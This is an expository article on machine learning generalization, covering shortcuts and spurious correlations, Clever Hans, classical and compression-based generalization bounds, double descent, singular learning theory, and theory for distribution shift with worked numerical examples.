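# When and how machine learning models generalize: shortcuts, rules and changed conditions

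## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

In machine learning, generalization means performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data. A spam filter that recognized only the messages its makers had collected would be useless, because its purpose is to classify new ones. A model that answers a new case correctly may have stored similar cases, it may respond to a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, or it may compute the answer by the rule behind the data. These methods give similar answers on familiar material but different answers when conditions change. Researchers want to know in advance which method a given model uses, and what in the data, the model or the training caused it.

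### Networks, weights and distributions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the products in various combinations and applies a simple fixed operation, for example setting negative results to zero. These intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces the answer, which might be "dog" for a photograph or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next piece of text.

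Training sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly compares the network's answers with the right ones on a set of examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and contain whatever the network has learned, while the activations are computed anew for every input.

The training distribution is the process that produces the training examples, including how often each kind appears. Pet photographs from one website, for example, might show more dogs than cats, mostly indoors. Developers commonly shuffle their collection and hold part of it back as a test set. This test set is in-distribution because its photographs, though new to the model, come from the same website and reflect the same user habits. Pictures from a wildlife camera would be out-of-distribution (OOD) because a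 different process produces them.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the error rate of a rule $h$ on a distribution $D$ as

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y],$$

the probability that $h$ gives the wrong answer when one draws an input $x$ and its right answer $y$ from $D$. The distribution is part of the definition. One network, with one set of weights, has one error rate on the website's photographs and another on the wildlife camera's. The share of mistakes on a held-back test set estimates the first and, without further assumptions, tells us nothing about the second.

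### Why the data do not fix the rule

In an example from the same paper, a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. Let $a$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $p$ be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule is "answer $a$". Another rule is "answer $a \oplus p$", where $\oplus$ (exclusive or, XOR) leaves $a$ unchanged when $p$ is 0 and flips it when $p$ is 1. Both rules have an error rate of zero on the training distribution. If a share $q$ of later photographs has a yellow top-left pixel, the first rule still has an error rate of zero, but the second has an error rate of $q$. When all of them have a yellow top-left pixel, the second rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

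More photographs from the same source would not help, since they would all have the red pixel too. The second, reversed rule is also not much harder for a network to represent. Aaronson and colleagues grant that no one seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way, and the example is useful for that reason. Something other than the data must exclude the reversed rule. The classical theorems of learning theory do not provide it, because they assume that test cases come from the training distribution.

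The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in 1946. A thing is "grue" if it is green until some future date, say January 1, 2030, and blue from then on. It is "bleen" if it is blue until that date and green from then on. Every green emerald anyone has seen is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. Goodman argued that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, doesn't rule out grue, because which hypothesis is simpler depends on the vocabulary. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" would be the more complicated term, meaning grue until 2030 and bleen from then on.

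Aaronson and colleagues try to avoid this problem by fixing the features a learner uses. In their model, each object has a time $t$ and a value $e$, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. "Green" depends only on $e$, whereas "grue" depends on both $e$ and $t$, so a learner that favours rules with fewer features picks green. They base a theorem about changed data on this idea. The approach answers Goodman only for someone who accepts that some features really are given in advance, and they concede that the choice of coordinates for data can be arbitrary.

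Saul Kripke's 1982 version concerns arithmetic. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "plus" she always meant addition and not "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past sums fit both. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the past sums.

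An obvious objection is that a learner does not pick blindly among the rules that fit, because it has an inductive bias, something that makes it settle on one rule rather than another. There is good evidence that bias has this effect. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Either shape or position was therefore enough to solve the training problem, and the researchers note in a popular version, The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, that nothing in the set-up gave a reason to expect one over the other. The network learned position, and was reduced to random guessing when position no longer indicated the category. It was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel.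 A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over the image, could not have learned position, by design, so it would have learned a different rule from the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues list the training data, the loss (the formula that scores mistakes during training) and the optimization method as further sources of bias.

Barman and colleagues reply by asking where the bias comes from. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computation, so an engineer can always set one up to add. But that does not give the model a general ability to follow rules or show that it can learn a new one. They find an appeal to the model's dispositions no more convincing, because the sceptic can ask what shows that the disposition is for plus and not for quus.

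This argument has some force as a claim about justification, but it proves less than it seems to about what a given network does. A network with fixed weights computes one particular function, and anyone can enter 68 + 57 and check the output. Inductive bias can explain why training arrived at that function. Kripke's puzzle still poses a problem for testers, because any finite list of problems that a model gets right also fits some quus-like rule that differs from addition just beyond the list.

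### Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran a long series of tests, which he reported in *Clever Hans*. In one, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, according to Pfungst's description, quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020). In another test, Hans wore large blinders. He was correct in 82 percent of the 44 trials in which he could see the questioner and 24 percent of the 25 in which he could not. In another 39 trials it was doubtful whether he could see the questioner, because he kept straining to look round the edge, and he scored 72 percent.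 Von Osten had counted such doubtful trials as unseen, which made it appear that Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, which cued Hans to start tapping. When he reached the right count, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, which cued him to stop. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signal on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

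Hans tapped until the questioner's head moved. Unlike memorized sums, this rule gave correct answers to problems he had never met, as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. He therefore generalized by the usual test, which uses new cases from the same source. His rule relied on what machine learning calls a spurious correlation, a link between a feature (here, the head movement) and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject that begins with the horse, explains that these links are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. The two numbers were the core features, which determine the sum under all conditions.

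A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and so fails when the correlation no longer holds. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their behaviour, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. They describe nested sets of rules. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also succeed on new data from the same distribution. This last set contains both the shortcuts and the intended solution, but only the intended solution also succeeds on OOD tests. In the stars and moons example, classifying by position passes every in-distribution test. Counting white pixels does too, because the moons were smaller.

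The definition depends on the word "intended", and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". People decide that shape is the right answer and position the wrong one, since nothing in the pictures determines this. Geirhos and colleagues advise crediting a model with a high-level ability only when a shortcut cannot adequately explain its results. This cautious rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the model has the ability, but it isn't evidence that a particular model uses a shortcut. They accept that deep networks can acquire high-level abilities.

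### Four ways to add two numbers

An example from addition shows how the terms differ. A training set might, by an accident of how it was collected, contain only problems that add a three-digit number to itself, such as 146 + 146 or 318 + 318. At least four methods would fit this data.

A model that memorizes stores the training problems with their answers and can only guess at the rest. A second method is a shortcut, which is to double the first number and ignore the second. The third is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives right answers over a limited range of inputs. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence for such a heuristic in real language models. They produce a sum from left to right, although carries move from right to left, so they look one digit ahead to predict a carry. For 147 + 291, the hundreds digits sum to 3 and the tens digits sum to 13, which carries 1, so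 the first digit is 4. The heuristic can fail when the digits one place ahead sum to 9, because the carry then depends on a column further to the right. The fourth method is the general rule, which is to add column by column from the right and carry.

The table shows what each would answer, with a lookahead solver that assumes no carry when in doubt.

| Problem | Stored answers | Double the first number | One-digit lookahead | Column addition |
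|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 + 146 (in the training data) | 292 | 292 | 292 | 292 |
| 147 + 147 (new, same kind) | a guess | 294 | 294 | 294 |
| 147 + 291 | a guess | 294, wrong | 438 | 438 |
| 147 + 255 | a guess | 294, wrong | 302, wrong | 402 |

A test on new problems of the same kind as the training problems would expose memorization, but not the shortcut or the lookahead heuristic. The heuristic makes no mistakes on such problems, because twice a digit is always even and so never 9. On three-digit problems with evenly spread digits, it would get the hundreds digit wrong about 4.5 percent of the time, because one in ten pairs of tens digits sums to 9 and a carry arrives from the units in 45 percent of those cases. The shortcut, doubling, works only because of how somebody gathered the data, while the heuristic relies on a fact about arithmetic that holds in most cases.

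### Three marks of a general rule

People often ask whether a model has "deep knowledge" of a subject. Education research similarly distinguishes surface learning, such as rote study that gets a student through a multiple-choice exam, from deep learning, which carries over to new problems. Deep knowledge has three signs that can be tested.

The first is that answers stay the same under irrelevant changes. Swapping two numbers, or writing them in other symbols, doesn't change their sum. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier findings that models good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers for A + B and B + A. The tester must already know the rule to say which changes are irrelevant.

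Second, the rule extends to larger cases. Adding numbers with more digits takes more steps, but the procedure is the same. A failure on longer numbers is hard to interpret because, as Barman and colleagues note of their own tests, such numbers are also harder for the model to represent, whether or not it can add.

The third mark is reuse in new tasks. Barman and colleagues took 214 pairs of school word problems with the same structure and different stories. In one pair, a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each; a laboratory then makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. A model had to write a general formula for the first problem, here $(a-b-c)d$, and apply it to the second. Two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion weights, scored 91.6 and 90.2 percent when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9 and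 72.0 percent when they used their own formulas. The direct scores showed little of this difference between the models, though some of the school problems may have been in their training data, which could have raised the direct scores.

These marks separate models that have a rule from those with brittle heuristics only by degree. On long numbers, each extra digit of lookahead cuts the lookahead solver's errors roughly tenfold, and a solver that looks ahead to the last digit is as reliable as column addition. Real models also fall between the extremes. When Barman and colleagues built helpful biases into several models, the models added correctly at lengths further beyond those seen in training, but their accuracy still fell at greater lengths.

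## Theory of generalization to data of the same kind

A model can reach a low error rate on its training examples by memorizing them, so a low training error does not guarantee a low error rate on new cases, even when they come from the same distribution. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which the training error is close to the error rate on the whole distribution. The difference between these two error rates is called the generalization gap.

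### The classical bound

If a rule is chosen before seeing the data, its training error estimates its error on new data of the same kind, and the estimate gets more accurate as the sample grows. A learner, however, picks a rule that fits the examples, and if it has enough rules to choose from, some will fit by luck. The classical theory therefore measures how flexible the whole class of available rules is. For a neural network, this class contains every function the network can compute with some setting of its weights.

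The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Aaronson and colleagues restate a well-known theorem that Blumer and colleagues proved in the 1980s. Suppose that some rule in the class $\mathcal{H}$ gives all the right answers, and that the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

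$$m \ge \frac{C\,\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H})}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on the distribution they came from. The guarantee holds for any distribution and any way of choosing among the rules that fit.

Large networks do not meet the condition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) construct a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights that can fit any labels for $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights are enough. The networks the researchers trained on it had more than a million. These networks have a VC dimension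 at least as large as the training set, so the theorem requires more examples than there are. Good results from such networks don't contradict the classical theory, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, because the theory implies nothing when its conditions do not hold.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested a possible defense of the classical account, that training reaches only a small part of the class and the flexibility that counts is therefore much lower than the number of weights suggests. They replaced the labels of the training images with random ones, so the images held no information about the labels. A version of Inception, an image network, with 1.65 million weights still got 100 percent of the training labels right. On the test set it scored 9.78 percent, about what guessing among ten categories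 would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 percent in training, but scored 85.75 percent on the test set. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random labels. Networks could also fit images of pure noise, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

The result rules out any explanation based only on the network, its size and its training procedure, since these stayed the same while test accuracy dropped from 86 percent to 10. This excludes explanations based on VC dimension or on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of rules fits random labels on average and must be near its maximum here. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one example changes, does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two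 cases either.

Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, does not explain why the network generalizes. The network already generalized well without it, and adding random image cropping and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy on the true labels by about three points, to 89.05 percent. The choice of network mattered far more. A fully connected network of similar size also fitted the true training labels perfectly but scored only 52.39 percent on the test set.

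These results show that networks could memorize when the labels are true, but not that they do. When the researchers randomized only a share of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, including the random ones, and test error rose gradually with the share. Sterkenburg and colleagues call a perfect fit that does little harm "benign interpolation", and they show why bounds on the generalization gap cannot explain it. If randomness in the labels gives even the best rule an error rate of 0.1, a model with no training errors has a gap of at least 0.1, however many examples it is trained on.

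Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a mathematical analysis by Bartlett and colleagues (2021) that suggests how a model can fit noise without making its predictions much worse. In certain linear models and simplified two-layer networks, the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noisy examples and barely changes the function between them. Other theorists argue that storing individual examples helps with rare cases.

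### Double descent

Textbooks used to draw test error as a U-shaped curve, which fell as added weights let a model capture more of the pattern, then rose as the model began to fit noise. Counting arguments of this kind, which Freeborn (2026) summarizes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, implied that models above a certain capacity should mainly memorize their training data. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that test error rose as models approached the size at which they could just fit every training example, but fell again beyond that size, sometimes below its earlier minimum. In the experiments of *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the simplest one that could fit the data.

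*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the curve with a linear model. Finding $d$ weights that fit $n$ examples means solving $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns. When $d$ equals $n$, there is normally one exact solution, and it has to fit all the noise in the data, often with extreme weights. When $d$ is larger, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and the usual methods pick the one with the smallest weights overall. Each input feature in Wilson's model is the right answer plus independent noise. With more features, the solution spreads its weight over more of them, and the noise tends to average out.

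Wilson traces double descent at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite a 2023 critique by Curth and colleagues, who found that the second descent disappears for several other learning methods when model size is measured by the effective number of parameters. They did not examine deep networks, but whether or not the finding extends to them, the raw number of weights is a poor guide to how badly a model will overfit.

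### Counting bits instead of weights

A bound of a different kind uses the length of a model's description. Suppose that somebody fixes, before seeing the data, a code that assigns strings of bits to classifiers. At most $2^K$ classifiers can have a description of $K$ bits. For any one of them, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its training error by more than $\epsilon$ on $m$ independent examples is at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$, by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one of them is then at most $2^K e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

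$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. A network can have any number of weights, as long as the function it learns has a short description. With 100 million examples and a description of 1 million bits, the gap is at most about 0.06. A network of 100 million weights stored at 16 bits each takes 1.6 billion bits, and the formula then gives more than 2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so that bound is uninformative, or "vacuous".

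In theory, the best value for $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the classifier. Nobody can compute it in general, but the size of any compressed file of the classifier gives an upper limit. Wilson's recipe is to train a network, measure its training error, compress the network and use the file size as $K$ in the formula.

This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. Almost every random labelling of 50,000 images with ten categories takes about 166,000 bits to write down, so a classifier that reproduces it needs a description at least that long. The formula then limits the error rate to 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be, because no error rate can exceed 1. For true labels, Wilson cites a 2022 result that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, with at least 95 percent probability.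 To get that limit from the simple formula above, the network would need a description of under 4,000 bits, even if it made no training errors. Researchers get descriptions nearly that short by letting the weights vary only along a small number of random directions during training, so that they need to store only the position along each.

### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the method to the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, treating each document as one example. The bound guaranteed that the compressed model would get at most 96.41 percent of next tokens (words or pieces of words) wrong, against 99.99 percent for random guessing. This guarantee is non-vacuous but very weak, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The uncompressed model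 predicted held-back text far better, at 4.35 bits per token against 10.53 for the compressed model (fewer is better), but its bound was vacuous.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents, which raised the number of data points, $m$, to 1.2 trillion. This let them use models that others had trained in the ordinary way, with only the precision of the weights reduced to 2 bits. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, their upper bound on the share of wrong next tokens was 47.50 percent with 7 billion weights and 58.26 percent with 70 billion. The larger model's bound is worse because of its size. At 2 bits per weight, the formula adds about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one, which more than accounts for the difference.

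Counting tokens narrows the guarantee, which covers new continuations of passages already in the data but not new passages. The researchers reply that an estimate of the quantity they bound correlates closely with performance on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. This is modest support, because most measures improve together as models grow.

A smaller experiment in the same paper compared memorizing with learning a rule. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on integer sequences generated by short arithmetic programs and on random sequences of the same integers. As they reduced the precision of the stored weights, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the structured ones. A rule takes fewer bits to store than a memorized list, so the models could retain it at lower precision.

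### Why training might find simple functions

The description-length bound applies to a compressible network that fits the data. It does not explain why ordinary training produces such networks, since training does not optimize for short descriptions. One proposed explanation is that most settings of a network's weights encode simple functions.

Suppose, as an idealized case, that a machine reads programs of $N$ bits and that a certain function needs only the first $K$ bits, after which the machine ignores the rest. The other $N-K$ bits can take any value, so at least a fraction $2^{-K}$ of all programs compute that function. A function that needs 10 bits turns up about once in a thousand random programs, and one that needs 40 bits about once in a trillion. If weights behave roughly like program bits, a learner that picked at random among the weight settings that fit the data would usually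 get one of the simplest functions that fit.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported such a bias in 2019 for networks that compute functions of a few yes-or-no inputs. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, use the same idea to explain why deep networks generalize. Wilson cites a more direct test from 2022, in which Chiang and colleagues drew random weights, instead of training, until they found a setting with low loss. The resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Geiping and colleagues (2021) had already removed the random selection of examples from training and lost little accuracy. Wilson concludes that the quirks of the training algorithm can help but are not necessary for respectable generalization.

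If the simplest function that fits needs $K$ bits, the guessing experiment should take about $2^K$ draws, so it works only on easy problems with small networks. Applying its result to a large language model is therefore an extrapolation. Wilson also reports that larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, and calls the reason an open question.

### Singular learning theory

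The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed a more exact account of the competition between fit and simplicity, called singular learning theory. It deals with Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over all weight settings and moves probability towards those that fit the data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, who are proponents of the theory, give its central approximation. After $n$ examples, the probability of the region around a solution depends on

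$$n \times \text{loss} + \lambda \log n,$$

where the loss is an average per example and a lower total means a higher probability. The number $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. It is small when the weights can move a long way from the solution before the loss rises much.

The second term comes from measuring the range of weights that remain probable. After $n$ examples, a setting keeps a substantial share of its probability, roughly, only if its loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum. For a single weight $w$ with its best value at 0, and 10,000 examples, this range extends 0.01 from 0 if the loss rises as $w^2$ and 0.1 if it rises as $w^4$. The range shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The negative logarithm of $n^{-\lambda}$ gives the term $\lambda \log n$.

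The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the $\lambda$ term only logarithmically, so the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose a simpler solution, which might be a shortcut, has a loss higher by 0.001 and a $\lambda$ lower by 50. With 100,000 examples, its higher loss adds 100 to the sum of the two terms and its lower $\lambda$ subtracts about 576, so it is preferred. With a million examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 and the lower $\lambda$ subtracts about 691, so the more accurate solution is preferred. The switch comes at about 670,000 examples. If both solutions had the same loss, the simpler one would be preferred however much data there were.

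In practice, networks learn by gradient descent, not by Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state that gradient descent need not find the most probable weights. They only hypothesize that the Bayesian results carry over to gradient descent, with later training steps behaving like larger values of $n$. The order in which networks learn is weak evidence for this hypothesis. Small language models learn which tokens tend to follow each other before they learn longer patterns, as one would expect if simple solutions come first. But simplified linear networks also learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and one can derive this from the training process without any Bayesian argument.

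### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiments with random labels that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization, and they republished their paper in 2021 with "still" added to the title. Wilson disagrees, because polynomials can behave the same way and don't need a new theory. A polynomial with powers up to 150 can fit pure noise perfectly, yet it fits a straight line to data that lie on one if the penalty on its coefficients increases with the power. In Wilson's view, polynomials and neural networks both combine a very flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones. Bounds based on description length, known for decades, cover this combination.

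Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" has changed its meaning. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of rules, which has a provable link to generalization. The newer accounts rely on a preference for simple individual rules, and which rules are simple depends on the language that describes them, as Goodman argued with "grue". Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem.

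The derivation of the bound supports this objection, because it uses only the fact that there are few short strings. The theorem would still hold if someone gave the shortest strings to grue-like classifiers, though it would rarely be useful. Wilson accepts that any code is allowed and that a badly chosen one merely makes the bound loose. But the theorem does not assume that the world is simple. If a network fits its data and compresses well, the guarantee follows. The 16.6 percent figure for CIFAR-10 was proved for a particular network, so Wilson is right that existing mathematics can be applied to large networks.

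The bound does not explain why networks that learn from real photographs or text turn out to be compressible. Wilson argues that both neural networks and real-world data favour low Kolmogorov complexity. This claim about the world needs its own evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a general appeal to a simple world explains much. They consider it more promising to look at how people collect and organize data, since a collection sorted into ten clear categories may contain simple patterns partly because of the sorting. This explanation works less well for internet text, where collectors do little more than gather whatever counts as language. A preference for simple functions may therefore succeed for different reasons on different kinds of data.

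## Theory of generalization when the data change

No theorem can guarantee good results under every possible change in the data, because the new data could consist entirely of cases the model gets wrong. Theories of out-of-distribution generalization therefore assume some relationship between the training data and the new data. They also have to explain which rule training selects when several fit the training data but only some still work on the new data.

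### A bound for a changed distribution

A spam filter trained on the mail of existing users may have to work for a new user whose messages nobody has labelled. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. The training distribution is the source $S$ and the new distribution is the target $T$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every rule $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

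$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the error rate on the source. The last, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class can reach. If $\lambda$ is large, no rule works well on both distributions, and training on the source alone offers little hope. The middle term measures how far the two distributions differ, as seen by the rules in the class:

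$$d(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl|\Pr_S[h\neq h']-\Pr_T[h\neq h']\bigr|.$$

It takes the pair of rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between source and target.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that attains $\lambda$. Wherever $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of $d$, that rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most $d/2$. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors, since at least one of them is wrong whenever they differ. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

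Disagreement between two rules doesn't depend on the right answers, so in principle $d$ can be estimated from unlabelled examples. The estimate adds a further term to the bound,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class and $m$ the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution. With a million examples from each, a VC dimension of only 1,000 and 95 percent confidence, this term alone is about 0.68. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions.

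More data would not solve the other problems. Because $d$ depends on the worst pair of rules, it can be large even when the change is harmless. In the red-pixel example, the intended and reversed rules go from never disagreeing to always disagreeing, so $d/2$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Aaronson and colleagues make this objection to all bounds of this kind. For neural networks, nobody can search all pairs of rules, and a partial search gives too low a value of $d$, which invalidates the guarantee. Computing $\lambda$ requires labels from the target, which the user lacks. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), bounds of this type inevitably contain such a term.

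In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) list 25 bounds from this literature and report that none of the papers that proposed them computed the full bound. They then computed four bounds, two of them adapted from earlier work, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The conditions were favourable, since every kind of target image also occurred in the source and the same image always had the same label. All four bounds were still above 1. Some fell below 1 when the researchers used part of the training data to choose a reference network and measured only how much later training changed that network. The tightest bound that needed no target labels weighted each source error by how much more common such images were in the target than in the source. The researchers assumed they knew these weights exactly,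 which a user with real data would not.

### Rules that use few features

The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues requires the two distributions to match only on certain features. Suppose the right answer depends on at most $k$ of the $n$ input features, and let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be a class of rules on $k$ features that contains the true one. If the number of training examples satisfies

$$m \ge C\,\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k)+k\log n}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

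then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule of this kind that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on the training distribution. It has the same guarantee on any new distribution in which the features used by the learned rule or by the true rule occur in the same combinations, with the same frequencies. All other features may change arbitrarily.

The second part follows from the first, because whether the learned rule is wrong on an example depends only on the features that it or the true rule uses. If those features have the same joint distribution, the error rate is the same. It would not be enough for only the true rule's features to have the same distribution. The reversed rule for cats and dogs also uses the pixel, whose colour changes, so the theorem does not guarantee that its error rate stays the same.

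The learner does not need to know in advance which features matter, and searching for them requires surprisingly few extra examples. With $k$ relevant features out of $n$, the VC dimension of the combined class is at most $4\,\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k)+10k\ln n$. For ten features out of a million, the second term is $100\ln(10^6)$, or about 1,380. The distribution of the relevant features also need not be exactly the same in the training and new data. If no substantial event involving these features is more than ten times as common in the new data as in training, the learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many examples. When no rule in the class is perfect, the version of the theorem for that case again includes $\lambda$.

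The theorem assumes that training finds a rule with few features, which for neural networks is what one would most like to prove. An ordinary network mixes all its inputs in the first layer, and a single pixel is rarely a meaningful feature. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the result to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, where each direction is a weighted combination of features. This fits networks better, but searching over directions can require far more training examples than searching over features. For ten directions in a million-dimensional input, their bound on the VC dimension is more than 20 million, and they show that growth in proportion to the input dimension $n$ is unavoidable in general. They leave open how an algorithm could find the right directions.

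They also tried the idea on United States census data. They trained a linear model on Californian records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 input columns the model used. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two income classes, fell from 86.8 percent with about 100 columns to 77.3 percent with about 700, although accuracy on held-back Californians was 87.5 percent or slightly higher in both cases. The denser models used columns whose distribution differed more between the states, which is consistent with the theory. But a developer who chose the model that did best on the held-back Californians would have used about 450 columns and scored 86.2 percent in Texas, so ordinary model selection would have avoided most of the loss.

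### A linear example

A model with two inputs can show how training can favour a cue over the core feature. The training set has 100 examples, each with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is always $0.1y$. The cue equals $y$ in 90 examples and $-y$ in the other 10. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. It can classify every training example correctly using the core feature alone.

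Training minimizes the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$, where $s$ is the model's sum. When both weights are zero, all examples count equally in the gradient, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of label times feature. That average is 0.1 for the core feature and $0.9-0.1=0.8$ for the cue. After this step, the cue's weight is eight times the core feature's. The cue's values are also ten times as large, so it contributes 80 times as much to the sum, and the model misclassifies all ten exceptions.

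With further training, the exceptions make the model rely more on the core feature. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent with this loss approaches the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that put the output for every example at least 1 from zero on the correct side. If $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of the core feature and the cue, the 90 ordinary cases require $a+b\ge 1$ and the ten exceptions require $a-b\ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are 10 for the core feature and 0 for the cue.

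The limit is different if the cue is perfect in training. Only the constraint $a+b\ge 1$ remains, and the smallest weights that meet it are about 0.99 for the cue and 0.1 for the core feature. The core feature contributes only about 0.01, so the model gets every case wrong when the cue reverses. The table shows each stage for steps of size 1, and a negative number in the last column means a wrong answer.

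| Stage of training | Core contribution | Cue contribution | Sum when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 0.005 | 0.4 | −0.395 |
| After about 1,000 steps | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| After about 10 million steps | 11 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Maximum-margin limit (rescaled) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum-margin limit, perfect cue | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 |

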